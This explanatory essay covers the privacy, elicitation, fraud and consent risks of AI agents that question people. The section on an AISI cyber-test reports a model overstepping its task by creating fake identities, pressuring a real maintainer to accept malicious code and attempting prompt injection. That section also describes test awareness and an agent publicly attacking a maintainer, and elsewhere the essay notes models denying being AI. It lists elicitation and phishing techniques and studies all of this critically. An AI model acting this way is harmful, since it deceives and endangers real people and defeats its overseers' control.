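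Anthropic published 1,250 interviews from the first test of its interviewer after removing some identifying details. The interviews were about using AI at work, a subject hardly anyone would consider sensitive. Tianshi Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found that widely available AI agents could still link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works, and in some cases to one person. *AgentDoxx* (2026) reports a first pass over all 1,250 interviews that produced a high-confidence candidate for 124 (9.9%), but these matches had not been verified, so the true share may be lower. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) tried to identify 33 of the scientists, but the true rate remains uncertain because someone has to check each match by hand.

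Zhan and colleagues decided not to publish any of the conversations from their study. When they tried to anonymise them, they could easily replace names and addresses, but a sequence of jobs and dates could still identify someone.

### Which harms researchers have measured

Researchers have measured discomfort, false answers and how often a model can guess a trait or find a person. Evidence for the later harms that people fear most is mostly indirect. Staab and colleagues warn of stalking and targeted political campaigns, and a scammer could use the same facts to sound convincing. But none of these experiments followed participants to see whether anyone misused what they had said. Such misuse would be hard to trace, since someone denied a job because of an inferred illness is unlikely to connect the rejection to a chat months earlier. Few researchers study even how models infer personal facts,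 and *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) puts this research at 5.8% of published work.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who used chatbots for companionship tended to report lower well-being, especially if they disclosed a lot. Of the conversations with the most disclosure, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18.0% suicidal thoughts. These findings can't show that disclosure lowered well-being, because people who are already unhappy have more distress to talk about.

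### People who were never in the conversation

When people answer questions about their own lives, they often reveal information about others. One participant in Zhan and colleagues' trial gave a chatbot the names, addresses and occupations of siblings, along with childhood memories. The person who wanted to change jobs said the employer paid badly. Some participants protected themselves by lying or skipping questions, but the siblings could not do so and probably never learned about the conversation.

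Questions about work can also draw out private information about other people. Suppose an AI interviewer asks a nurse what makes the job hard, and the nurse mentions a young cyclist who died on the ward on Tuesday after refusing a transfusion. The nurse doesn't name the cyclist, but a local news report about the accident could. Contextual integrity explains the problem by examining five parts of the information flow. The sender is the nurse, the subject is the cyclist, and the information is a medical decision. At a ward handover, the recipient would be another nurse and the terms would be medical confidentiality. In the interview, the recipient is a company that studies working conditions, and the terms are whatever the nurse clicked to accept. The nurse's agreement doesn't make the new recipient and terms acceptable, because the confidentiality was owed to the patient.

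An employer's information is a harder case. A clerk who tells an AI journalist that the company hides safety failures also breaks workplace norms. The theory's second step is to consider whether a flow of information serves wider values, and this could well justify the clerk's disclosure. It would be much less likely to justify giving the same company's customer list to a rival's sales agent.

An AI system that questions many people can also combine what they say about somebody else. If it asks 30 employees of one firm about their week, one might mention that the manager leaves early on Thursdays, another that the manager has stopped drinking coffee, and a third that the manager now parks near the door. Each remark is harmless on its own. A human interviewer who spoke to three of the 30 might miss the pattern, but a model that reads all 30 answers could make a reasonable guess that the manager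 is ill or pregnant, even though no employee said so.

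## When does questioning become social engineering?

Social engineering means getting people to give up information or access through deception or pressure. The company that asked those 30 employees about their week did this if it wanted to know about the manager's health and asked about the week because nobody would have answered a direct question. If it wanted to know about workloads and learned about the manager's health by accident, it collected too much information, which is a privacy problem but not social engineering.

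Questioning can become social engineering when an AI system lies about who it is or why it wants to know, or when it uses pressure, such as a threat or an invented deadline. Less obviously, the system can ask a series of harmless questions whose answers together reveal something the person would have refused to tell it. For example, a companion chatbot might ask a user, over a month, about a first pet, a childhood street and a mother's maiden name. Each question suits a friendly chat, but the three answers together might get a stranger past a bank's security check.

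Criminals often combine these methods. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), a study of scam detection, uses a script based on real phone scams. The caller poses as a prosecutor, falsely accuses the person of involvement in a crime and claims to be recording interviews with suspected victims. The caller does not demand bank details until the fourth of five stages.

Questioning becomes social engineering when it relies on deception; charm alone is not enough. In the trial by Zhan and colleagues, sympathetic chatbots got people to talk, and sympathy is not deceptive. The chatbots also promised confidentiality, which would be a lie if an operator made that promise while planning to sell the answers.

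Omissions are harder to judge, because nobody tells people everything about why they are asking. A reasonable test counts only the omitted facts that affect what an answer could do to the person who gives it or to someone else, such as who will receive it and what they will combine it with. Counting every fact that would have stopped the person from answering is too strict, since somebody might refuse a survey on learning that its author supports a rival football team. The Instagram agent that told people two days late that their answers would train an AI is a borderline case under this test, though it helps that most of its questions were about things like flowers in a vase.

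### Elicitation

Security agencies warn their staff about a kind of questioning that may involve no lie at all. A brochure from the FBI (2015) describes elicitation as a conversation meant to collect information that isn't readily available, "without raising suspicion that specific facts are being sought". It works because people like to be helpful, to seem well informed and to correct other people's mistakes, and because they underestimate what their knowledge is worth to somebody else. The brochure lists 21 techniques, including these:

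| Technique | What the asker does | Does it need a lie? |
|---|---|---|
| Bracketing | Guesses a high and a low figure so that the person supplies the exact one | No |
| Good listener | Listens patiently and validates feelings until the person confides | No |
| Macro to micro | Starts with the economy, works down to the person's own project, then goes back up | No |
| Target the outsider | Asks a supplier, friend or relative, who may not know what to keep quiet | No |
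| Survey | Hides the few questions that matter among others, under a harmless stated purpose | Usually |
| Deliberate false statement | Says something wrong so that the person corrects it | Yes |
| Ruse interview | Poses as a recruiter and asks about recent projects | Yes |

Many chatbots praise the user, repeat the user's words back and validate feelings by default, even when their operator has no interest in the answer, so this is poor evidence of a deliberate attempt to extract information. The warning signs given to researchers are unreliable for the same reason. The US SECURE Center's *NSF SECURE Elicitation* (2025) tells researchers to watch for subtle questioning, professional requests, flattery and attempts to exploit their expertise. Most of the emails that AI agents sent to Jeff Sebo and Henry Shevlin fit that description, but most seem to have been requests for money, work or a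 conversation.

An AI system's main advantage in elicitation is that it can store every answer and return to a subject months later, whereas a human collector has to steer each conversation while remembering what came up weeks earlier. The *BTAC Bulletin* (2025), from the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), warns that details which seem harmless individually can serve elicitation and manipulation once combined. An operator could also divide the questions among several agents, so that no recipient hears enough of them to become suspicious.

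The FBI suggests that people who suspect elicitation point to public sources, give a vague answer or reply "Why do you ask?" Asking why is a good first response to an AI agent, because an honest agent can explain why it wants the information, but it gives little protection against an agent whose operator has told it to lie.

### What AI adds to a fraudster's work

The most direct danger comes from people who tell an AI system to deceive. Phishing, the best-studied form, uses a message to trick its recipient into opening a harmful link or giving up a password. Spear phishing tailors the message to one person. An early trial, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), sent emails to 101 people in four groups and counted how many clicked the link.

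| Who wrote the email | Share of people who clicked |
|---|---|
| Control group (ordinary phishing emails) | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with a person checking | 56% |

The human experts did as well as the AI, so the trial is no evidence that AI writes more tempting emails than skilled people do. Tailoring seems to have made the difference. About 40% of people in the two AI groups said personal details made them trust the message more, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the control group. Having a person work with the AI added almost nothing. This is more worrying than a higher click rate would have been, because human labor is the expensive part of writing these emails.

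*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compares AI-written emails with phishing emails collected by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. A separate group of participants rated each set. The groups scored similarly on a test of phishing knowledge (0.51 and 0.58), and the difference could easily be due to chance. The AI-written emails seemed more realistic and less suspicious. Among the 35 AI-written emails, those that seemed more personal tended to arouse less suspicion (a correlation of −0.49). These are ratings, however, and people pay more attention when rating emails in a study than when clearing an inbox.

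Romance-baiting is a fraud in which the scammer builds a friendship or romance over weeks before steering the victim into a fake investment. Gangs run much of it from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, often with trafficked workers. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders, most of them survivors of such compounds. One said that workers had to learn a target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations, and that the scam team then decided whether the target was worth pursuing. People readily give a chatbot several of these facts, but few would if they knew the answers would be used to choose fraud victims.

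The researchers also tested whether an AI could do the friendly chatting involved in a scam. For seven days, 22 participants exchanged messages with two partners. They believed both were people, but one was an AI agent that imitated human texting. They reported more trust in the AI (p = 0.007), and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human operators. The sample was very small and nobody lost any money, so the gap could be quite different in a real fraud. But an AI could be useful to a gang even if it did slightly worse than a person.

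Evidence about phone calls is further removed from real harm. Rachel's calls to Irish pubs showed that an AI voice can pass for a person when nobody is expecting one. But in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), listeners knew that some of the voices were synthetic and heard only the openings of scam calls, without any request for personal data. Such an experiment can test how well people recognise an AI voice when they are listening for one, but it can't measure how many would give the caller their bank details.

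### Fraud before AI

Human fraudsters did all of this long before language models existed, and the phishing trial suggests that the best of them are at least as good at it as AI. The objection that AI adds nothing new is therefore reasonable if AI only replaces human fraudsters, but when a tailored lie takes little effort to produce, fraudsters can target many more people.

Suppose a fraudster can take $1,000 from one in 500 people who get a tailored message, so each message is worth $2. If a worker earning $10 an hour needs half an hour to research the target and write the message, it costs $5 and isn't worth sending. The fraudster will therefore write only to people with at least a one in 200 chance of paying. If software can write the message for ten cents, it becomes worth writing to anyone with a better than one in 10,000 chance. Being too poor or too careful to justify half an hour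 of work no longer protects people, even though the messages are no more convincing.

Gressel and colleagues found the same pressure on labour in romance-baiting. They report that 87% of the work is scripted conversation that AI could take over, and that gangs already use language models widely. The 87% comes from the staffing of a single division of about 300 people in Myanmar, so other compounds may differ. Gangs might also keep their workers for a while, because coerced labour is cheap and the present system is very profitable. If they do switch, they will need fewer buildings, leaving police with fewer to raid, but they may also traffic fewer people.

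Filters that check message content do little against romance-baiting scams, because a scammer's kind message can be word for word the same as a sincere one. Three popular filters, from Meta, Google and OpenAI, flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations in the study. Asking the model whether it was human didn't help either. Models from all the major vendors denied being AI, even when the researchers had explicitly told them to disclose it.

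CREST's *The A to Z of Information Elicitation*, from a British centre for security research, cites a finding that warnings about phone-based social engineering still worked after one week but were useless after two. A warning that arrives during the call avoids this problem. *SCRIPTMIND* tests such warnings by showing the same simulated scam to three groups, one of which gets no AI alerts, and examining reactions such as whether people intend to hang up. Alerts may be less effective on a real call, because hanging up on someone who says you are about to be arrested is harder than intending to hang up on an actor in a video.

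### Police personas

The people who direct an AI system to deceive sometimes work for the state. In April 2025, the news site 404 Media reported, in an investigation published with *Wired*, that a New York company called Massive Blue was selling US police a product named Overwatch, which runs AI personas that talk to suspects by text message and on social media. The personas in a presentation for police included a 14-year-old boy, meant to draw out adults who prey on children, and a lonely, divorced 36-year-old woman described as a "protest persona". Pinal County, Arizona, had signed a $360,000 contract. The reporters found that the technology had led to no known arrests as of summer 2024.

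Both personas depend on a false identity, so both meet the definition of social engineering. Whether police should use them is a separate question. Undercover officers also lie about who they are, and many people will accept a fake teenage persona if it stops a real teenager from being abused. The case for the protest persona is much weaker, because going to a protest is not a crime and someone who confides in a lonely stranger may have given no grounds for suspicion.

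The time it takes to deceive each person limits undercover policing, as it does fraud. An undercover officer can keep up only so many friendships, so a police force has to decide who is worth the officer's time. That limit incidentally protects people who have done nothing wrong. Software could befriend everyone who joins a campaign's group chat. A court that would readily approve one such conversation with a suspect might not approve 5,000 with people who merely share an opinion.

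### An agent that lied to finish a test

The AI Village agents invented endorsements while promoting their poverty tool. Nobody had told them to, and they were pursuing a goal that most people would applaud. A more serious case occurred in July 2026, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which AI agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The institute ran the test 122 times with seven models, deliberately leaving internet access on and turning off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. In ten runs, an agent went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI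 cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the test. It researched the project's volunteer maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. An outside developer opened the code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers, and the maintainer rejected the change. AISI found no resulting harm. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and had seen no earlier case in which a model aimed this kind of social engineering at real people.

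AISI accepts part of the blame. Its instructions in some runs wrongly implied that the agent had to go beyond the intended limits to succeed, and AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether Mythos 5 simply thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. They replayed the run from just before the model submitted its code, with every website simulated, and added up to 16 pieces of evidence to its working notes that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. When they asked it separately, Mythos 5 usually agreed after about four additions that an attack would harm someone real and was out of bounds. But it went on attacking in every replay, even with all 16.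 When they also added a section to the notes forbidding the attack outright, it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) points out that the questions and the attacks came from separate runs, so Mythos 5 did not admit to the harm and then cause it in the same run. The result is still worrying, because a developer can't learn by asking an agent how it will treat strangers. Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning". The model's bad arguments all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it treated a file for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they lack the training data to show it.

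In Anthropic's own replays from early points in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, but only 13% after Anthropic edited its earlier reasoning to mention that real people might be hurt. From the middle or end of the attack, it stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the transcript showed that the developers were real. Anthropic suspects that a kind of momentum keeps the model going, which would also explain AISI's result, since those replays began when the attack was well under way. If so, a check before an agent first writes to a stranger will do more good than one after the third email.

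Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver the code | Main reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
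| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that it shouldn't attack, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it couldn't, so GPT-5.5 might do worse in an easier setting. The table also doesn't count lies told to people, because a model can deliver code without deceiving anybody in conversation.

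Newer Anthropic models look much better, beginning the attack between 0% and 13% of the time in Anthropic's replays. However, they also recorded suspicions that they were being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. They may have become more honest or better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. It might act differently with a real maintainer.

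These were hacking tests with safeguards off, and an agent asking shops for prices has far less reason to invent a colleague. But an agent that can't get an answer it needs faces a mild version of the same problem, and it can pretend to be someone more persuasive. Agents have also pressured people in real use. Anthropic describes how an agent running on OpenClaw, the assistant that Chris Boyd used, submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reconsider.

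### When the recipient deceives the agent

An agent that questions strangers can put them at risk. It can also be deceived, because it has to read their replies and some of those people will lie.

The simplest way to deceive the agent is to answer its question falsely. In the earlier example, learning Hall B's price was worth $12. If B always quotes $76 and the agent believes it, the agent always hires B, whose final bill is equally likely to be $76 or $124. The agent then pays $100 on average, the same as if it hadn't asked, and doesn't know that the answer was worthless.

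A reply can also contain instructions. A language model receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's email as the same kind of text, so it can mistake one for the other. Security researchers call exploiting this confusion prompt injection, and Mythos 5 tried it on the maintainers' own AI coding tools during the AISI incident. In the same set of tests, one agent left public messages explaining how to reuse the accounts it had created. Later agents found and followed these messages, which came from outside their task but were not an attack.

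The damage depends on what information the agent has. Simon Willison has warned of a "lethal trifecta" in AI agents: access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted people and a way to send information out. An assistant that questions businesses for its user can easily have all three, because it has information about the user, reads replies from strangers and can send email.

The recipient may not even need a trick to get private information. Suppose Hall B answers, "We may have that date. Could you send us the customer's calendar for June so we can look for alternatives?" An agent trying to complete the booking might attach it. The human weaknesses in the FBI's brochure also describe a well-trained assistant, which is polite to strangers, answers sincere questions truthfully and corrects mistakes. If the hall writes, "This is for the retirement party, isn't it?", a helpful agent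 may reply that it is for a support group for people with cancer. The hall may not have meant to draw out this information, but its question has the same effect as a deliberate false statement, and the user has lost control of a fact that the booking never required.

Each extra recipient adds to this risk. If one in 100 strangers would try to exploit an agent, an agent that emails four of them has about a 4% chance of reaching at least one who would, and an agent that emails 25 has about a 22% chance. Even an operator that doesn't care about other people's time therefore has a selfish reason to contact fewer of them, though it may ignore the risk if the data belongs to a customer.

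Some products limit who can reach the agent, as OpenAI does with texts to its dots. An agent whose job is to ask strangers questions can't block them, so its operator has to limit the information it has. To get a price from Hall B, for example, it needs only a date and the number of guests. With so little information, the agent will sometimes have to ask the user for a missing detail.

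## What counts as consent to being questioned by an AI system?

Limiting what an agent knows protects its user, but not the person who answers its questions. That person's protection depends partly on what they have agreed to. Someone who replies once can seem to have agreed to four things: being contacted, having their answer used for the task, having it stored, and having it used to train a model.

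Suppose an Irish company sells joint supports and uses an AI agent to write advice for its customers. The agent finds a work email address for Anna, a physiotherapist in Cork, on her clinic's website. It emails her to ask how she treats tennis elbow in people who won't stop playing. Anna replies with four paragraphs, one of them about a patient. The agent uses her method in an article and saves her reply, and the company later trains a model on that reply.

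| Permission | What Anna did | Did she give it? |
|---|---|---|
| To be contacted | Let the clinic publish her address for patients | Not for this purpose |
| To have the answer used for the task | Answered the question | Yes, if the email described the article honestly |
| To have it stored | Nothing | Only for as long as the article needs it |
| To have it train a model | Nothing | No |

### Does replying count as consent?

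Anna is an adult, nobody made her answer, and people ask and answer questions by email every day without consent forms. These facts are a good argument for letting the agent use her method in the article. They can't justify the original email, because Anna replied only after receiving it and may have answered out of politeness. They also can't justify using her reply for training, which the email never mentioned.

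If the company added the line "By replying, you agree that we may train our models on your answer", Anna would be informed, but she couldn't help with the article without also agreeing to the training. Under the EU's GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, so the company should ask about training separately and treat silence as a no. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), Spain's data-protection regulator, the AEPD, suggests letting people choose by type of data, type of use and recipient.

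Anna's own AI assistant might also answer for her. The AEPD warns organisations against letting agents give consent automatically without some kind of control. If her assistant agreed to the training while she was treating a patient, the company would have her consent on record even though she had never seen the request.

### Who has to justify using the answer?

The GDPR puts most duties on the "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Here that is the company, even though the agent chose Anna. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces a similar law, took the same view in October 2026. Its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said agents' autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

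The developer of the underlying model may also want to train its models on Anna's reply. That would be a separate use that needs its own justification, and the AEPD expects the company to check its suppliers' terms for such uses.

A company based outside the EU might not have these duties. The GDPR applies to foreign companies when they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, and asking one question about tennis elbow may count as neither. It also exempts purely personal activity, so it probably wouldn't cover someone with tennis elbow whose assistant asked Anna about it.

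### Consent or legitimate interests?

A controller needs a legal basis for everything it does with personal data. The company could realistically rely on either Anna's consent or its own "legitimate interests", which can justify using her data without consent if they pass a three-part test.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, explains this test in a draft document, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which was open for comment until 30 October 2026. The guidelines cover software that copies web pages to train AI, so they apply to Anna's address only by analogy. However, they state that publishing personal data does not amount to consenting to its collection.

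The company's interest must first be lawful, clearly described and real. Preparing advice about joint injuries qualifies, but keeping Anna's answer in case it is useful later does not.

The company must also need the data, which means no less intrusive method would work equally well. Asking a question is sometimes the less intrusive method. In an AEPD example, an organisation wants to know whether an employee is on an event's guest list. It could download the whole list, but asking the organiser about that one person would expose nobody else's data. Training is harder to justify, because a model might learn something from Anna's method, but that doesn't require her name, her clinic or her patient.

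Finally, the company must weigh its interest against Anna's rights and what she could reasonably expect. A physiotherapist with a public work address can expect a professional question, but she has much less reason to expect that her answer will train a commercial model. According to the EDPB, telling people about a use doesn't by itself mean they could reasonably expect it.

The company can therefore make a fairly strong case for sending the email and using the answer in the article. It can make a plausible case for training on Anna's method with all personal details removed, but only a weak one for training on the whole email.

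Consent would be simpler here than in web scraping, because the agent is already writing to Anna and can easily ask her. The EDPB considers consent mostly unworkable for scrapers because they have no direct relationship with the people whose data they copy. The law does not require the company to rely on consent just because it is easy to get, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed stating explicitly that AI developers can rely on legitimate interests. Asking would still be better, since the company would not have to guess what Anna expects.

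### What the first email has to tell her

The GDPR has different notice rules for data that comes from the person and data that comes from elsewhere. Anna supplies her answer, so the company must notify her about it when collecting it. Her address came from the clinic's website. The company would normally have up to a month to notify her about that, but if it uses the address to contact her, it must notify her in the first message at the latest.

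The simplest way to comply with both rules is to put all the required information in the first email. It should identify the company, say where the agent found the address, and explain why the company wants the answer, its legal basis, who else will receive the answer, how long the company will keep it and what rights Anna has. A few sentences and a link to the details could cover this. The GDPR has no general rule requiring the email to say that an AI wrote it, but without this, Anna would have a poor idea of what will happen to her reply.

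Controllers can sometimes skip individual notices about personal data obtained from other sources if giving them would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB accepts this exception for a developer that collects 20 years of forum posts without names, but not for one that collects recent posts from 5,000 people whose email addresses it has. A company that is already emailing someone could not justify using the exception for that person's data.

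### Reusing the answer later

Suppose the company planned only the article and thought of using Anna's answers for training six months later. Under the rule of purpose limitation, data gathered for one stated purpose may not be freely reused for another. If Anna's consent was the legal basis for the article, the company needs new consent for training. If the basis was legitimate interests, it can consider whether training is compatible with the original purpose. It must then look at how closely the two purposes are connected, the setting in which Anna answered, how sensitive the data is, how the reuse could affect her and what safeguards exist.

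Writing an article about tennis elbow and a later one about golfer's elbow would probably count as compatible purposes. Training a general-purpose model is a much bigger change, because the model could use what it learned in almost any conversation. Even if the company decides that the purposes are compatible, the AEPD states that it must tell Anna about the new purpose before starting.

Regulators are still working out what these assessments should look like for agents. The ICO ran a call for evidence on agents from 8 October to 20 November 2026, which contained 30 requests (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). Eight concern transparency and three concern fairness and purpose limitation, including a request for real examples of compatibility assessments. The answers will inform guidance and a statutory code.

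### The patient in the fourth paragraph

Anna's description of her method is not health data about anyone. But if her fourth paragraph mentions a 17-year-old on the county tennis team who had two steroid injections before coming to her, those details could identify the player even without a name. The GDPR prohibits using identifiable health data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, and Anna cannot consent for her patient.

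The exceptions were not written with AI training in mind, and Jameson notes in *Mind the gap* that none fits model development neatly. For web scraping, the EDPB leaves open the possibility of a narrow exception, based on a court ruling about search engines. The developer's activity must resemble a search engine's. The developer must also collect sensitive data only incidentally, have been unable to tell beforehand whether the data was there, and take steps to stop it spreading.

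The company would struggle to use this opening because it asked a clinician about treatment, so it should have expected a story about a patient, and because it can check one email far more easily than a billion web pages. The agent should ask Anna not to mention patients, and the company should delete any patient details before it stores her reply.

### Taking an answer back

If the company relies on Anna's consent, she can withdraw it at any time. If it relies on legitimate interests, she can object, and the company must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. In either case, she can then usually ask the company to erase her data, and it normally has a month to respond.

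The company must erase the email and also check the agent's memory, its logs and the training set, which is harder. The AEPD expects organisations to design agents' memories so that people can exercise these rights, and warns that an agent might otherwise use one customer's details when dealing with another.

A trained model is much harder to correct. It stores what it has learned as billions of numbers, and no single group of them is Anna's email. The company could retrain the model without the email, which may cost a great deal, or filter the model's output so that it doesn't repeat her details, which hides the data without removing it. Researchers are developing "machine unlearning", which tries to remove the influence of particular training data, and the EDPB treats it as a possible alternative if it can one day guarantee deletion. According to Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how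 businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, the ICO accepts that removing someone's details from a trained model remains an open problem.

In some cases the model may contain no personal data to erase. EU regulators accept that a model can be anonymous if the chance of getting personal data out of it is insignificant. If Anna's email was one of billions of training documents, the model may hold no recoverable trace of her. But a small model trained repeatedly on 500 physiotherapists' replies might reproduce hers almost word for word.

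Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a law firm's commentary, criticises the EDPB for still requiring what it admits is difficult. The criticism is fair for data that developers have already used in training. For new answers, the company could wait 30 days before training on them, so that Anna can change her mind while deletion still works. The EDPB's suggested safeguards include a right to object in advance. The company could instead keep the answers in a separate database that the model searches, since it can delete entries from a database.

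### The same email in the United States

Anna would have far fewer rights over her reply if she lived in the United States, which has no general federal privacy statute. About 20 states have privacy laws, but most exclude people acting in a business or professional role. California's is the main exception, though it covers only larger companies and those that deal heavily in personal data.

The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, binds most clinics and the contractors that handle patient data for them. It would limit what Anna could reveal about her patient, but it usually would not apply to the company that received the email. Anna and her clinic would therefore bear almost all of the duty to keep the patient's information private.

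The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, such as training on Anna's answer after promising not to. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete face-recognition models built with users' photos. Deleting the whole model solves the technical problem of erasing one person's data from it, but Anna could not demand such an order herself.

### Children

Suppose the agent writes to a 14-year-old tennis player who has posted about a sore elbow. In the EU, when an online service offered to children relies on consent, a parent must give or authorise that consent for anyone under 16. Countries can lower the age to 13, but Ireland has kept it at 16. An unexpected email may not count as such a service, but the company would still struggle to show that a 14-year-old understood what model training involves. The legitimate-interests test also gives extra weight to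 children's rights, and the EDPB tells developers to leave out websites used mainly by minors.

In the US, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act protects only children under 13, so it would not cover this player. It requires online services that are aimed at children under 13, or that know a user is under 13, to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information. When the FTC updated its rules in 2025, it said that sharing a child's data with others to train AI is not integral to a service, so parents must be able to refuse it separately.

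Both systems work poorly if the agent doesn't know how old the recipient is. An email address rarely reveals someone's age, and asking for a date of birth means collecting more personal data. An agent can at least avoid contacting school teams and youth forums, and stop when a reply mentions homework.

### When questions become research

Research ethics sets stricter requirements for the questioner than data-protection law does. The main US regulation is the Common Rule, which governs research that federal agencies conduct or fund. Many universities apply it more widely. It defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Asking one question for an article wouldn't count, but writing to 200 physiotherapists to compare their treatments and publishing the results probably would.

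It is less clear whether Anna would be a human subject. The Common Rule covers people *about* whom an investigator obtains information, and a question about tennis elbow is arguably about the injury, not Anna. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) uses a wider definition that includes anyone who contributes information to researchers. This definition suits AI training better because a model can learn from Anna's reply even if the reply isn't about her.

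Informed consent requires researchers to explain that the project is research, what it is for, what taking part involves, its foreseeable risks and benefits, how they will protect confidentiality and whom to contact. Researchers must also tell people that they can refuse or stop. When a study collects identifiable information, the Common Rule also requires researchers to say whether they might remove the identifiers and use the data in later studies. Many simple surveys of adults are exempt from these detailed consent rules.

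AI research papers often don't mention whether participants consented. McKee looked at papers involving human participants at two large AI conferences. At NeurIPS, 133 of 304 (44%) reported getting consent, and at AAAI, 14 of 534 (3%) did. Some of the other studies may have got consent without reporting it.

An agent that designs its own study cannot take responsibility for it. The AI Village agents promised participants an ethics approval that they could not get, and only Sage's staff could be held to account for that promise. The person or institution that starts such a study should count as its investigator. An ethics board approves a plan in advance, but an agent may think of a better question halfway through. The board could approve a range of questions and name a person who must agree to anything outside it.

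### The Zurich experiment

People also change their plans after approval. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers were testing whether AI could change people's minds.

*We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) describes a university study that posted comments under invented identities, including a trauma victim and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The university's ethics board had approved arguments based on values, but the researchers then tailored replies to AI guesses about each user's age, race, gender, location and politics without asking the board to approve the change. They also falsely told the AI models that the users had given informed consent.

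The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking it. They had reviewed the comments for harmful content before posting them. The university at first defended the project, calling its insights important and its risks minimal. The moderators replied that others had already studied AI manipulation extensively without experimenting on people who had not consented. Willison reports in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the moderators also rejected novelty as an excuse.

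People who post on the forum invite strangers to reply, so the researchers had something close to the first of the four permissions. But the forum's rules limited that invitation to humans, and inviting strangers to argue does not mean agreeing to take part in an experiment.

A better defence of the Zurich study would have been its realism. Alpert and Adams point out that OpenAI studied persuasion with arguments from the same forum by recruiting testers to rate them. That method is clearly more ethical, but people who know they are rating arguments may react differently from people defending their own beliefs. However, the Zurich study gave up much of this advantage. It did not control for other bots and trolls on the forum, and its instructions to the AI forbade lying about facts but allowed it to invent a life story. As Willison notes, the results might show only that debaters, human or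 AI, do better when they can make up personal experiences.

People can also consent to some deception. The Common Rule exempts certain harmless experiments that mislead adults about their purpose, if the participants agreed beforehand that they might be misled. The Zurich researchers, who later decided not to publish their results, could have recruited forum members on those terms, though the experiment would have been less realistic.

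### What survey codes add

Market researchers had rules about questioning strangers long before AI interviewers existed. The ICC/ESOMAR code, an international code for market and opinion research, requires researchers to identify themselves promptly, explain the general purpose of a study and respect a refusal. A research firm that uses an AI interviewer still has these duties. The code's 2025 revision also asks researchers to be open about their use of AI and to have humans oversee it.

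The industry also forbids selling disguised as research. If the Irish company called its email a survey and then offered Anna a discount on elbow supports, it would break that rule even if every question was harmless. But these codes mainly bind members of trade bodies, and a company with an email agent doesn't need to join one.

### Asking permission to ask

Requiring consent before any contact is a problem because a message asking for consent is also unsolicited. Asking first can also increase the burden on recipients. Suppose an agent wants to question 100 physiotherapists, of whom 20 would answer. If it asks for permission first, it sends 100 requests and then 20 questions. Putting the notice and the question in the same email takes only 100 messages, one per person.

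This objection holds against asking people by email for consent to contact them, but not against asking for the other permissions, which an operator can request in the same message as the question. An operator can also look for permission that people have already given, for example by joining a research panel or inviting questions on a public page. People can also refuse in advance, as in the Guinndex's notice to AI agents. The law on spam and automated calls sets further conditions for the first message.

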